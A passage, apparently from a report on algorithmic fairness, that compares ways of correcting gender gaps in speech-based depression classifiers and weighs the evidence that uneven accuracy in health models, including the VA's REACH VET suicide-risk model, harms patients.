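Here n is the number of training examples, n_gender and n_label count the examples of that gender and with that label, and n_group counts the examples that share both. For depressed men, for example, the formula takes the number expected if depression were unrelated to gender and divides it by the actual number. For DAIC-WOZ this gives 63 × 31 / (107 × 14), or 1.30.

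| Group | Recordings | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed women | 17 | 0.75 | 12.7 |
| Other women | 27 | 1.16 | 31.3 |
| Depressed men | 14 | 1.30 | 18.3 |
| Other men | 49 | 0.91 | 44.7 |

After weighting, depressed people make up 29% of the women and 29% of the men. The formula doesn't change the total for each gender or each label, so the imbalances between genders and between labels remain. To remove those too, a developer can use 107 / (4 × n_group), which gives the four combinations of gender and label equal total weight. Each depressed man then counts 1.91 times and each non-depressed man 0.55 times.

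The one-cue calculation shows how much the choice matters. The rows are for a model that has access to the speaker's gender, assuming the cue is equally strong in women and men.

| DAIC-WOZ training data | Sensitivity, women | Sensitivity, men | False alarms, women | False alarms, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 67% | 47% | 14% | 6% |
| Reweighing | 56% | 56% | 9% | 9% |
| 27 men without depression dropped | 67% | 67% | 14% | 14% |
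| 14 recordings per group, or equal influence | 77% | 77% | 23% | 23% |

All three corrections close the gap, but the model still misses between 23% and 44% of depressed people, depending on the correction. The corrections differ in where they put the threshold for everyone, and fairness between women and men doesn't determine where it should be.

Neither dropping nor weighting data adds information. If depression sounds different in men, the model still has to learn the difference from 14 men, and a large weight only makes any unusual man among them more influential.

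Weighting does not guarantee equal sensitivity on real data either. Haghbin, Rashidi and colleagues (2026), in *The Voice of Equity*, trained speech models to classify people as healthy, mildly impaired or having Alzheimer's disease, and tested them on 412 people. In one model, sensitivity averaged over the three classes was 57.7% for women and 57.2% for men. Weighting by subgroup and diagnosis raised it to 72.0% for women and 62.1% for men, widening the gap from half a point to about 10 points. In the other model, the gap grew from almost nothing to 5 points. Haghbin and colleagues call weighting the most consistent improvement in equal opportunity, but although it raised sensitivity, it also increased the difference between women and men.

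### Making new examples

A developer can add recordings to the smaller groups instead of dropping some from the larger ones. The simplest way is to copy existing recordings, which has much the same effect as weighting. Another way is blending, which averages the features of two people from the same group, such as two depressed men, in random proportions. Blends always lie between the recordings they come from, so they vary less than real speakers do. Cheong and colleagues got mixed results from blending on video diaries, wrist-sensor data and schizophrenia recordings.

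Another way to add examples is to synthesize speech. Haghbin and colleagues had a language model write transcripts typical of a given diagnosis and group, and a text-to-speech program read them in a voice sampled from a real participant with that diagnosis. They also tried *voice conversion*, which keeps a person's words but replaces the voice with someone else's. Voice conversion worked best of their methods for adding examples, but it raised women's sensitivity only slightly in one model and helped neither gender in the other.

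Depression adds a further difficulty because pitch and timing reflect the illness as well as the speaker's identity. A synthetic male voice is useful only if it carries the signs of depression as men show them, and a developer with recordings of few depressed men has little data for training a synthesizer to reproduce those signs. *DepFlow* (2026) tries to isolate the signs of depression with an encoder that compresses a recording into 32 numbers. The encoder learns to predict PHQ-8 severity from those numbers while discarding information about who is speaking and what the person says.

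### Hiding gender from the model

Deleting the gender entry from the data is easy but seldom enough, because other variables can still act as proxies for gender. In a large test on a different illness, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, predicted past heart attacks from a US health survey of 442,067 people. Their model detected a larger share of men's cases than women's, with an average gap of 12.8 points over five runs. Deleting every term that involved sex cut the gap to 4.3 points.

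*Adversarial training*, which Yang and colleagues applied to voice features, also aims to remove the proxies. A shared network produces compressed numbers that feed both a depression branch and a gender branch, and training works backwards from the errors of both. The software reverses the sign of the gender correction when it reaches the shared network. The gender branch therefore keeps getting better at recognizing gender, while the shared network gets better at preventing it. A constant, λ, sets how strongly the reversed correction counts.

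Removing all information about gender would force the model to make errors when depression rates differ between women and men. If the numbers representing each voice held no trace of gender, the model would flag the same share f of women and of men. Its error rate among women would be at least the distance between f and the share of women who are depressed, and likewise for men. The two error rates would then add up to at least the difference between the depression rates, even if the voice revealed depression perfectly. That difference is 16 points in the DAIC-WOZ training set but only about 2 points at the 2013 population rates. The conflict therefore comes mainly from how researchers recruited the sample, and a developer should equalize the depression rates before hiding gender.

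Gender is also hard to remove from speech without losing other information. In *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) synthesized 120 sentences in 24 voices and ten speaking styles and ran the clips through ten speech networks. They measured how much the directions that encode the voice overlap with those that encode the meaning. Where the overlap was larger, outputs differed more between groups of speakers (a correlation of 0.93). An add-on that separates voice from meaning, without deleting either, cut the overlap by 72% and roughly halved the gaps between groups. All the voices came from one speech synthesizer, and none of the tasks involved depression.

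### Adversarial training on depression interviews

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Adversarial Training for Mitigating Gender Bias in Speech-based Mental Health Detection*, applied the method to E-DAIC, the extended set of US interviews. They started with three networks already trained on large amounts of ordinary speech and cut the interviews into segments of about 10 seconds, using 7,073 for training and 2,067 for testing. The table gives F1 for the depressed class.

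| Network | Men, before | Men, after | Women, before | Women, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| HuBERT | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| WavLM | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Flagging every piece | 0.32 | – | 0.85 | – |

All the scores rose a little. The gender gap in these scores shrank by about 1 point for wav2vec 2.0 and half a point for HuBERT but widened by nearly 3 points for WavLM, although Kim and colleagues conclude that the method remarkably reduced the gap.

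The last row shows how little the networks had learned. In the test set, 74% of the women's pieces and 19% of the men's come from depressed speakers. At those rates, a program that flagged every piece would have a higher F1 than all three networks for women and all but HuBERT for men. F1 rises with the share of depressed people, so much of the difference between women and men in the table comes from the make-up of the test set.

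The overall results look much better after the correction, with average F1 up by as much as 13 points (for HuBERT), but they are inconsistent with the results by gender. F1 for everyone must lie between the F1 for men and the F1 for women, yet HuBERT's overall F1 after the correction is 0.58, higher than both gender scores (0.34 and 0.49). WavLM's results have the same problem.

The 2,067 pieces come from only 56 people. In *FAIR_XAI*, Chiang, Brennan and colleagues (2026) report error counts and gender ratios for E-DAIC that fit a test set of 43 men, 9 of them depressed, and 13 women, 8 of them depressed. The women's false-alarm rate would then be based on only the five women who were not depressed.

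### Subtracting the effect of gender

Hu and colleagues replaced the voice input with a learned number to find what their model would predict from gender alone, then subtracted that prediction. Training adjusts the number separately to bring the predictions made without a voice as close as possible to the ordinary ones.

They trained on the 142 DAIC-WOZ interviews with public labels and tested on the other 47. In the training interviews, 38% of the women and 24% of the men are depressed. Their published scores are enough to work out how many people each version flagged. The two designs differ in how they summarize the audio.

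| Design | Correction | Depressed women found (of 7) | False alarms, women (of 17) | Depressed men found (of 7) | False alarms, men (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STA | none | 5 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| STA | 19 recordings per group | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| STA | blended examples | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| STA | subtraction | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| NetVLAD | none | 6 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| NetVLAD | 19 recordings per group | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
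| NetVLAD | blended examples | 6 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| NetVLAD | subtraction | 5 | 2 | 6 | 3 |

Subtraction detected two more depressed men in each design, but two fewer depressed women in one and one fewer in the other, although Hu and colleagues write that recall improved for both genders. The STA model flagged women 2.6 times as often as men before the correction, and men 1.4 times as often as women after it. Depression rates in the test set are the same for men and women, so the correction seems to have overshot.

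Hu and colleagues also point to a smaller gap in accuracy between women and men, which fell from 2.9 to 1.3 points in the STA design and from 3.4 to 0.7 in the other. In each case the gap shrank because the model classified one more woman correctly. With blended examples, which they rank lower on fairness, the model detected one more depressed man in each design without missing any more depressed women, but differences of one or two people are too small to rank the methods.

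### Telling a language model to ignore gender

A developer can make this kind of correction to a language model without retraining it, by writing the correction into the instructions. Junias and colleagues saw small changes from such an instruction. Chiang and colleagues tested two small models that can process text and images. They gave the models a written summary of each E-DAIC interview, including the person's gender, then added rules to ignore gender and race, reason step by step and correct any demographic assumption.

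With these rules, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-Vision found 7 of 9 depressed men instead of 5, and 7 of 8 depressed women instead of 5. It also raised 13 false alarms among the 34 other men instead of 3. Balanced accuracy slipped from 74% to 72%, so the rules mostly made the model readier to flag people. (These counts by gender are again the ones that fit the published ratios.)

The other model, Qwen2-VL, flagged 55 of the 56 people, so its sensitivity was equal for women and men. Chiang and colleagues credit the instructions for this, but the model had already flagged 54 people without them, including everyone who was depressed.

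### Separate models and separate averages

A developer can train one model on women and another on men. This suits cases where the signs of depression differ by gender, and it prevents either model from using gender as a shortcut. But at least one model then has half the data or less, and in the anorexia study by Solans Noguero and colleagues the gap between women and men widened. Each model also learns the depression rate of its own gender, so the threshold for men would still be higher, as in the first row of the one-cue table.

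A simpler approach keeps one model and measures each voice against the average for the speaker's gender. In *Disentangling Depression from Cognitive Decline in Elderly Speech Using Concurrent Clinical Assessments* (2026), a model for older adults that used two vocal resonances raised 48 false alarms, 43 of them among women. Among people without depression, it flagged 38% of women and 9% of men. These resonances differ between female and male voices regardless of mood. The paper suggests using gender-specific averages to correct for this but does not test them.

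Such averages can introduce bias. A larger share of the women than of the men in DAIC-WOZ are depressed, so in the one-cue example the women's average is 0.25 standard deviations higher than the men's. Subtracting each gender's average then makes a woman seem less depressed than a man with the same voice. Taking the averages only over people without depression avoids this. The disparate impact remover that Park and colleagues used on call records has the same weakness, because it ranks each person within their gender and so removes real differences between genders along with false ones.

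### Separate thresholds

Separate thresholds leave the model unchanged. The developer takes validation data with recorded gender and uses the scores of the depressed men to pick a threshold for men that catches the desired share of those who are depressed. The developer then sets a threshold for women in the same way.

In the one-cue example on DAIC-WOZ, a threshold of 50% for everyone gives a sensitivity of 67% for women and 47% for men. Flagging women from a score of 61% and men from 41% gives both a sensitivity of 56% and a false-alarm rate of 9%. Reweighing gives the same rates. The two corrections also gave similar results in the heart-attack data. With one threshold, Bin Tareaf and colleagues detected 89.0% of men's cases and 75.4% of women's in one run. Separate thresholds cut the average gap in sensitivity to 1.3 points and reweighing cut it to 0.9, and each lowered specificity by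 less than 2 points. The gap in precision widened from 3.8 to about 7 points, because groups with equal error rates differ in precision when the illness is more common in one of them.

Separate thresholds can equalize both kinds of error only if the model ranks people equally well within each gender, which a developer can check by comparing the AUC for women and for men. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, did this for 133 models and some 700,000 medical images. Within a hospital, racial groups often differed in false alarms at the shared threshold but never differed significantly in AUC. Women and men differed significantly in AUC in only one dataset. Lotfinia and colleagues advise checking the thresholds before retraining, though they tested no correction. Changing the thresholds may not be enough for depression models. The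 phone-sensor model that Adler and colleagues tested had an AUC of 0.52 among men, which is barely better than chance, and a different threshold would not improve its ranking.

Small samples make the thresholds unreliable. If a developer sets the men's threshold to catch 11 of the 14 depressed men in DAIC-WOZ, the same threshold could catch from about 50% to 90% of other depressed men. A small study, *Sex-Equitable Machine Learning Prediction of Ankle Reinjury*, shows similar uncertainty. Separate thresholds cut the gap in error rates from 38 to 16 points, with a 95% interval from 4 to 43.

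### Five corrections in four populations

Dang and colleagues made the broadest comparison for depression. They predicted depression from questionnaires and health data, not speech, in four datasets with roughly equal numbers of women and men. LONGSCAN followed US children at varying risk of maltreatment, FUUS covers students in Nice, NHANES is a national US survey, and UK Biobank followed adults who were not depressed when they joined. The accuracy figures are for logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted risk factors.

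| Dataset | People | Depressed | Label | Balanced accuracy | Sensitivity, women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LONGSCAN | 911 | 40% | one question at age 18 | 62% | 41 points |
| FUUS | 4,184 | 13% | short screen, then a medical assessment | 62% | not significant |
| NHANES | 36,259 | 9% | PHQ-9 of 10 or more | 72% | 17 points |
| UK Biobank | 461,033 | 4% | later diagnosis, from hospitals or self-report | 73% | 11 points |

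Women had a higher depression rate in every dataset except FUUS, which is also the only one without a significant gap. Including equal numbers of women and men did not prevent a gap. Dang and colleagues attribute the smaller gaps in NHANES and UK Biobank to more people and more risk factors. The one-cue calculation suggests that the risk factors matter more than the number of people, since a weaker signal makes a model rely more on gender. FUUS has as weak a signal as LONGSCAN, but its depression rates are equal for women and men, so the model gains nothing by relying on gender.

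They compared five corrections. Three were deleting the protected attribute, reweighing and the disparate impact remover. The fourth, *calibrated equalised odds*, adjusts the scores of all groups until their miss rates match. The fifth, their own method, keeps the threshold at 50% for the better-served group and lowers it for the other group until that group's sensitivity on the training data matches that of the whole population. This narrows the gap without closing it. For example, if the model finds 80% of depressed women and 69% of depressed men, and two-thirds of the depressed are women, the men's target is about 76%.

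They ran the five on 32 scenarios, one for each combination of model type, dataset and attribute. The attributes included ethnicity, income, age and diabetes as well as sex. The score for each correction was a weighted harmonic mean of balanced accuracy (BA) and of one minus the largest sensitivity gap:

score = 1 / (0.8/BA + 0.2/(1 − gap))

Accuracy thus carries four times the weight of fairness. With a balanced accuracy of 72%, eliminating a 14-point gap counts about as much as gaining 2 points of accuracy. Dang and colleagues defend this weighting by arguing that most people would not call it fair to narrow a gap by detecting fewer ill people.

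Threshold adjustment scored best in 18 scenarios and reweighing in 12. Calibrated equalised odds and the disparate impact remover each scored best in one, and deleting the attribute never did. These counts don't show the margins, and the scenarios reuse the same four sets of people. A score that put more weight on fairness might also have ranked the methods differently. The result is still useful because the two methods that most often scored best are simple, and deleting the attribute, which many developers would try first, did worst.

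LONGSCAN is the exception, because every correction for sex significantly reduced balanced accuracy in that dataset. Dang and colleagues attribute this to the small sample. Sex was also the model's most important predictor there, so correcting for it removed much of the little the model had learned.

Correcting for one attribute often made the model less fair on others. Deleting an attribute was the most likely to do this, and methods that change only the model's output were the least likely. A clinic that equalizes sensitivity for women and men should therefore recheck fairness by age and income.

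Dang and colleagues suggest choosing the method to fit the clinical setting. Their threshold method finds more depressed men but raises more false alarms among men, and it leaves women's results unchanged, which suits primary care. Reweighing and the disparate impact remover also reduce false alarms in the better-served group, so they may suit specialist clinics with limited places.

### Whether the decision should use gender

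The main objection to separate thresholds is that they treat people with the same score differently. In the DAIC-WOZ example, a man with a score of 50% gets a follow-up and a woman with 50% does not. If the scores are well calibrated, she is just as likely to be depressed as he is. Flagged men will also be less likely to be depressed than flagged women, so some appointments go to people who need them less.

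Defenders of separate thresholds can answer that a single threshold also treats people differently, since a man must sound more depressed than a woman to reach it. Unless depression is equally common in both genders, a model that uses gender cannot treat people with the same score alike and also treat people who sound the same alike.

The strength of this objection depends largely on whether the score is right. If men in the population really are depressed less often, a man's lower score describes his risk correctly, and the objection has force. It is weaker if the difference comes from recruitment, as it probably does in the Norwegian movement data, or if the questionnaire missed some of the depressed men, since their scores would then be too low.

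Reweighing avoids two explicit cut-offs, and it needs the gender of the people in the training data but not necessarily of the person being screened. However, it still treats men and women unequally. In the example, a reweighed model gives a score of 50% to both a man whose risk is 41% and a woman whose risk is 61%. A clinician could not see this from the scores, whereas two published thresholds can at least be challenged.

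Separate thresholds also require a recorded gender for every person at the time of the decision. Some records lack it, and many systems offer only two gender options. A product could use the lower of the two thresholds for anyone without an entry, though this would cause more false alarms among them. Guessing gender from the voice would bring back the errors that separate thresholds were meant to remove.

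Hu and colleagues object that a threshold changes only the output and leaves the model's bias in place. This matters less if the model ranks people equally well in both genders, because the bias is then a shift in the scores, which a threshold can undo. A more serious worry is that the correction may not hold in new settings. Lotfinia and colleagues cite research in which medical imaging models corrected on one dataset were not consistently fair on others. A clinic whose patients differ from the validation data would have to reset its thresholds, and would need several hundred depressed people of each gender to do so precisely.

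Negeri and colleagues advised against separate PHQ-9 cut-offs for women and men. This is only a partial precedent for automated screening, because the PHQ-9 adds up answers without regard to gender and has no learned gender shift for separate cut-offs to correct.

### Equality by finding fewer people

When a model's sensitivity is 67% for women and 47% for men, a developer can achieve equal opportunity by raising the women's threshold until their sensitivity also falls to 47%. This helps no men, and the model misses 20 more of every 100 depressed women. Philosophers call this *levelling down*.

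Chiang and colleagues trained a classifier with a penalty on features that both influenced the prediction and correlated with gender. At both penalty strengths they tried, the classifier flagged nobody as depressed. Its sensitivity was 0% for both women and men, so its fairness gap was zero, and its accuracy was 70% because 39 of the 56 people were not depressed. They call the result useless and recommend rejecting any correction that improves fairness while prediction collapses.

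One response is to choose methods that cannot level down. The threshold method of Dang and colleagues leaves the better-served group's results unchanged, and the worst-group loss used by Junias and colleagues aims to improve results for whichever group is doing worst, without rewarding equality itself. Another is to report sensitivity and false alarms for each gender before and after a correction. If a group's sensitivity falls but its false alarms do not, the correction has made its results worse. In the STA model, subtraction detected two fewer depressed women but also gave three fewer women a false alarm, so whether women lost out depends on how one weighs those errors.

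A clinic can leave the better-served group's threshold alone only if it can take more referrals. Lowering the men's threshold until the model finds 67% of depressed men raises their false alarms from 6% to 14%, and those men also need appointments. If the number of appointments is fixed, giving more to men leaves fewer for women. In the one-cue example, using separate thresholds instead of one changes the total number of people flagged among the 107 DAIC-WOZ participants by less than one. The model then finds 7.8 of the 14 depressed men instead of 6.5, and 9.5 of the 17 depressed women instead of 11.4. Overall it finds 17.4 depressed people instead of 17.9. Whether to accept the correction depends on whether giving depressed men and women an equal chance of being found is worth finding half a person fewer out of 31.

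## Harm from uneven accuracy in health classifiers

Whether a clinic finds half a depressed person more or fewer matters only if being found does that person some good. To get from a gap in error rates to harm, an argument needs four premises:

1. The classifier misses ill people of one gender more often than ill people of the other.
2. Staff or patients act on the output, so a person it misses gets less care than a person it flags.
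3. No other route, such as a family doctor or the person's own request for help, catches those it misses in time.
4. The care they went without would have helped them.

If any of these is false, the gap does no harm of this kind, however wide it is. The size of the harm is roughly a product:

extra people harmed per 100 ill = gap in miss rate × share of flags acted on × share not caught another way × share whom care would help

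In the one-cue calculation on DAIC-WOZ, the model missed 53 of every 100 depressed men and 33 of every 100 depressed women, a gap of 20. If clinics follow up 90% of flags, general practitioners identify 47% of the patients the model misses (their rate for depression in general), and care helps 30% of those who get it, then for every 100 depressed people of each sex, about 3 more men than women go without care that would have helped them. The 90% and the 30% are invented, because research on depression classifiers has dealt almost entirely with the gap in miss rates.

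Researchers can measure harm by following real patients and comparing what happened to them, or simulate it by using past records to work out who would have received care under a different rule. Often they do neither and only infer from error rates that patients would be harmed. Rickman's test of care-record summaries is of this last kind, since it compared wording and did not follow any decisions about care. In the cases below, no one measured harm to women or men caused by a classifier working less well for their sex.

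### A score that decided who got extra care

The best-known case concerns race. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues examined a widely used algorithm that picked patients for a program of extra care. It used predicted health costs as a measure of need. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Black patients had cost less, partly because they had less access to care, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* reports that they were less likely than White patients to be in the program even when they were sicker.

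This supports the first two premises together, because the score affected who got into a program. The most quoted figure comes from a simulation in which a better target than cost would have raised the share of Black patients among those picked for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* also cites these percentages. The simulation only recalculated who would have been chosen, so it doesn't show how many of the patients left out found care elsewhere, or how much the program would have helped them. Obermeyer and colleagues also warned that they had studied one algorithm at one academic medical center.

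The same mechanism could apply to sex. A depression model trained on recorded diagnoses learns to identify people who saw a doctor, much as the care algorithm learned to identify people who had cost money, so it would classify men who avoid doctors as healthy.

### Chest X-rays

Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020), in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, varied the share of women in X-ray training data from 0% to 100% in 25-point steps. Each training set from their main source, a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection, had 48,568 images, and they repeated the experiment on 20 random splits. They gave women and men the same number of images of each disease to remove any difference in illness rates, so only the proportions of women and men changed.

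Larrazabal and colleagues trained neural networks to detect disease in chest X-rays. A network trained on men alone had a lower AUC for women than one trained on women alone, and the reverse held for men. When women supplied a quarter of the training images, average performance on women across 14 diseases was still significantly lower than when they supplied half. A network trained on equal numbers of images from men and women did about as well for each sex as one trained only on that sex. The pattern also held for two other network designs and a second dataset, CheXpert.

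So the proportion of women and men in the training data can matter by itself when their bodies look different in the images. But the public datasets are much less imbalanced than those in the experiment. Women supply 43.5% of the NIH images and about 40% of those in CheXpert, and Larrazabal and colleagues did not test any proportion between 25% and 50%. Later work also suggests the result is less general. Alloula and colleagues found that a group's share of the training data mattered in some tasks but not others, and Lotfinia and colleagues found a significant difference in AUC between women and men in only one of their imaging datasets.

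Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, asked which patients a classifier wrongly labels as healthy. They trained networks on three public collections and on all three combined (707,626 images from 129,819 patients). They measured the miss rate, the share of ill patients whom the network labelled "no finding". The rate was higher for women in MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and the combined set, and higher for men in the NIH set. Hispanic women had a higher miss rate than White women in MIMIC-CXR, the only one of the three collections that records ethnicity.

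The sex with fewer images did not always do worse. Women did worse in MIMIC-CXR, where 47.8% of the images are from women, but men did worse in the NIH set, which has a smaller share of women. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues note that the NIH hospital admits only patients whose illness its doctors are studying, so its mix of cases is unusual.

The groups that the networks missed most often also got the fewest false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues take this as a sign of selective under-diagnosis, because a noisier signal would raise both kinds of error. But the one-cue calculation gives the same pattern whenever illness is less common in one group and the model can tell the groups apart, as networks can tell women from men on a chest X-ray. This explanation fits another of their results. Although ill women were more likely than ill men to get a "no finding" result, women with that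 result were less likely to be ill than men with it, which the researchers attribute to differences in how common illness is.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that a clinic using such a network to sort patients would give lower priority to those it wrongly classifies as healthy. That is plausible, but no clinic used these networks, so the study measured only the errors and not their effect on care. The measured gap may also be inaccurate, because software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports. If radiologists overlook more disease in women, the real gap is larger than the measured one.

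*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found gaps in a newer kind of system, a model that learns from images together with text. The rate at which it wrongly called patients healthy differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40, a gap that comparing women with men would not reveal.

### Models trained on men's records

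In 2019, Google's DeepMind built a model that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden and sometimes fatal loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. DeepMind used the records of more than 700,000 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), 94% of them men. Piatek's *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works* reports that Jie Cao and colleagues at the University of Michigan later rebuilt parts of the model and tested it on 278,813 VA hospital stays and 165,359 stays at their own hospital. The rebuilt model performed worse for women in both sets of stays.

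To reduce the gap between women and men, Cao and colleagues added ten decision trees to the 160 in the rebuilt model. They trained the new trees on Michigan patients, among whom the sexes are more evenly balanced. The additions improved overall results at Michigan and narrowed the gap there, but the gap grew among VA patients. The results still differed after the researchers matched female patients at the two health systems on their characteristics. They ruled out a shortage of women as the explanation and suspect that VA staff treat women and men differently in ways that shape the records. If staff order blood tests less often for women, for instance, a model has less information about them, and records from another hospital can't supply what is missing.

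*An empirical study on KDIGO-defined acute kidney injury prediction* found no such problem in intensive care models trained on one sex and tested on the other. The scores differed at first, but the measure depended on how common kidney injury was in each group. Once the researchers corrected for that, the models transferred well between the sexes.

Models that predict liver cancer from the records of people with fatty liver disease performed worse for the sex they weren't trained on. *Developing deep learning-based strategies to predict the risk of hepatocellular carcinoma* reports that a model trained on men had an AUC of 0.927 for men and 0.834 for women. A model trained on women, with an earlier prediction date, had an AUC of 0.838 for women and 0.773 for men. Training on both sexes gave better results than training on either alone. The disadvantage doesn't always fall on women, as the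 title of *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease detection* shows.

All these researchers worked with past records, so no patient got better or worse care because of the predictions.

### The veterans' suicide-risk model

VA staff have acted on a suicide-risk model, REACH VET, since 2017, and the VA has tracked what happened to the patients. Each month the model scores everyone in VA care from their health records and lists the 0.1% at highest risk at each facility, about 6,700 people in total. A coordinator alerts each patient's clinicians, who review the treatment and contact the patient.

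The VA's suicide risk model used 61 variables. In May 2024, Glantz (2024) reported in *Artificial Intelligence*, an article for the Fuller Project, a nonprofit newsroom, that the model gave extra weight to divorced or widowed men but to no group of women. It left out sexual trauma during military service and violence by a partner, both of which are linked to higher suicide risk among female veterans. Disabled American Veterans had made similar criticisms that March, according to Government Executive's *VA is updating its AI suicide risk model to reach more women* (2024). The critics pointed out that the suicide rate among women veterans had risen by 24% from 2020 to 2021, compared with 6% among men.

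The VA replied that it had considered military sexual trauma among hundreds of variables, and that such trauma was not one of the strongest predictors. The Markup's *V.A. Uses a Suicide Prevention Algorithm To Decide Who Gets Extra Help* (2024) reports that Matthew Miller, the VA's director of suicide prevention, said divorce predicted suicide in men but not in women. Men's suicide rate remains higher than women's.

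Both sides can be right, because the VA's statisticians picked variables by how much each one improved prediction over all patients. Women make up about 9% of VA patients (some 800,000 of 9 million). If their suicide rate is half that of men, they account for about 5% of the deaths, so a factor that matters mostly for women can barely improve the overall score. It drops out even if it would greatly help find the women at risk. The same thing happened in the earlier example with two signs of depression, where the data was 90% men and the sign that most women showed lost out to the other.

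*Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) reports that 2,852 of the 40,816 patients flagged between March 2017 and December 2018 were women, or 7%. That is below women's share of patients but above the 5% that the rough calculation gives for their share of deaths. By that standard the model didn't flag too few women, though it may have flagged the wrong ones. Nobody has published its miss rates for women and for men, so it is unclear whether it found fewer of the women at risk.

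Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET suicide prediction*, recomputed the model's scores for five months of 2018. Of the 179 patients who died by suicide in an average month, 3 or 4 were on the model's list, so it missed 98.1%. This high miss rate limits how much harm a gap in accuracy between the sexes could add. If about 5% of the deaths are women's, a model as accurate for women as for patients overall would list roughly two of the women who die in a year, so a model that missed every woman would miss only two more. The gap could be larger for suicide attempts, because the list included 14.5% of the patients who attempted suicide or died by it.

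McCarthy and colleagues reported that clinicians tried to reach 43% of the listed patients in March 2017 and 86% in December 2018. McCarthy reported a figure of 99% by September 2021 in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, a set of VA slides.

Other ways of identifying patients at risk also miss most cases. The VA asks patients about suicidal thoughts with the ninth question of the PHQ-9, but McCarthy reports that 72% of suicides were among patients who had answered no. *Characterizing veteran suicide decedents that were not classified as high suicide risk* reports that more than 90% of the VA patients who die by suicide fall outside the high-risk group and get no targeted prevention. About half of the veterans who died by suicide in 2022 had used neither VA health care nor VA benefits, according to Government Executive's *Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk*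 (2025), so no model built on VA records could have listed them. Ordinary appointments may also be less likely to identify women at risk than men. Schoenherr (2026), in *Mental health care may not keep pace with needs of women veterans*, describes a survey in which women who had served since 2001 reported substantially more mental health and substance use problems than men, with no increase in their mental health appointments.

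The last premise, that the care helps, is harder to test because patients join the list at a bad time, often after a suicide attempt, and many would have fewer attempts in the following months anyway. McCarthy and colleagues therefore measured the change in patients' outcomes from the six months before they joined the list to the six months after, and subtracted the same change among patients just below the cut-off, who got no outreach. They then ran the algorithm on records from 2014 and 2015, before the program existed, and subtracted the difference they found in those records.

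During the program, the share of patients with a recorded suicide attempt fell by 10 percentage points among those on the list and by 4 among those just below it. In the earlier years, the share fell by 7 and 3 points. The difference between the groups therefore grew by 2 points, which is the estimated benefit of the program. This estimate rose to 5 points when the researchers adjusted for age and sex, and it is unclear why the adjustment would more than double it. Listed patients also had fewer psychiatric admissions and completed more appointments. If the program helps women as much as men, then for every 100 women whom a better model would have listed, between 2 and 5 had a suicide attempt that the program could have prevented. This harm is simulated, and because the list has a fixed length, each added woman would displace another patient, who may be harmed by losing the place.

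*The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk* (Dent, Cooper and McCarthy, 2025) found no sign that the program prevents deaths. The study followed patients for up to two years and used 266,246 observations, 92% of them of men. The estimated effect on suicide ranged from 25% more deaths at one year to 8% fewer at two, and every uncertainty interval included no effect. Detecting a 10% difference would have required about 1.4 million patients. Dent and colleagues suggest that the program may work less well for men, who tend to use more lethal methods. If so, being on the program's list helps women more than men, but the study did not analyze the sexes separately.

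The VA put a revised model, REACH VET 2.0, into use in June 2025. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025) reports that it includes military sexual trauma and partner violence and leaves out race and ethnicity. Its developers used 650 predictors and records from 2016 to 2019 for more than 7 million veterans. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* describes its performance as equitable across demographic groups but does not give separate error rates for women and men. Adding women's risk factors answers the critics' complaint about the inputs, but those error rates are needed to tell whether the model finds more of the women at risk.

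A fairer model can be less accurate. *Predicting firearm suicide among US Army veterans transitioning from active service* (2026) compared a model built for firearm suicides with one built for suicides by any method. The firearm model was fairer by sex and by race and ethnicity at every threshold, but the general model predicted firearm suicides better at the highest threshold. Fairness and accuracy may therefore conflict in a program that lists only the top 0.1% by predicted risk, because it uses a very high threshold.

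### False alarms and doing without the tool

Nearly everyone on the VA's list is a false alarm if the aim is to predict suicide. Only 0.05% of listed patients died by suicide within 30 days, and about 5% died by suicide or attempted it. The burden on patients seems small, since they get a phone call and a review of treatment, and Dent and colleagues found no change in deaths from all causes. The burden on staff is clearer, as some coordinators told Government Executive that large caseloads and small teams made it hard to pursue patients who did not respond. These evaluations did not include patients' accounts of whether the call had helped or distressed them.

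In depression screening, false alarms may affect women more than men, as they did in the German clinic study. A needless referral takes up an appointment and sometimes leads to needless treatment. In the Swedish cohort of older people, among those who were not depressed, women took antidepressants more often than men. Those women had not been screened by software, so the finding suggests only that extra flags might lead to more needless treatment.

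Critics of a biased tool should compare it with what would happen without it, since unaided clinicians also miss people unequally. In the same cohort, doctors had missed a larger share of the depressed men than of the depressed women. Wong and colleagues write that nearly half of mood and anxiety disorders around childbirth go unidentified, and that fewer than a quarter of women in Los Angeles are screened for them or told about them at medical visits.

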